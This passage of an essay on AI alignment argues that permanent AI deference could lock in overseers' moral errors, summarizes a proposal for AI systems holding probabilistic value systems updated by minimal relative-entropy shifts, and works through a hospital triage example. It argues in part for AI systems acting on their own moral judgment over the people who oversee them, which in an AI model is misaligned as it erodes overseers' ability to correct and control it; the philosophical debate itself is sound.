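Permanent deference could also preserve the overseers' mistakes. A machine that deferred to American slaveholders in the 1850s would have helped them keep people enslaved. Fixing the machine's values at that time would hardly have been safer, because it might have kept enforcing them after most people had changed their minds.

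*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) rejects both a final morality and unconditional obedience for reasons like these. It proposes that AI systems instead protect the people and institutions through which moral thinking develops, along with a minimum level of welfare for every being that already matters morally. Within those limits, an AI system would assign probabilities to many value systems and change them only as much as new moral evidence requires.

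Suppose the assistant gives L a probability of 0.3, H (save the most *healthy* life-years) 0.2 and W 0.5. New evidence then requires L and H to have a combined probability of 0.8. The smallest change that meets this requirement, measured by relative entropy, gives L 0.48, H 0.32 and W 0.2. The assistant shifts towards saving life-years but still gives W some probability, so it can shift back if later evidence favours treating the worst-off first.

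This would make today's mistakes easier to correct, and it suits evolving values better than obedience to one fixed group does. But keeping W at 0.2 gives the people who favour W no power over what the hospital does. They would need a vote, a right of appeal or some other way to change the assistant's rules, and someone would have to stop whoever controls the assistant from taking away that power.
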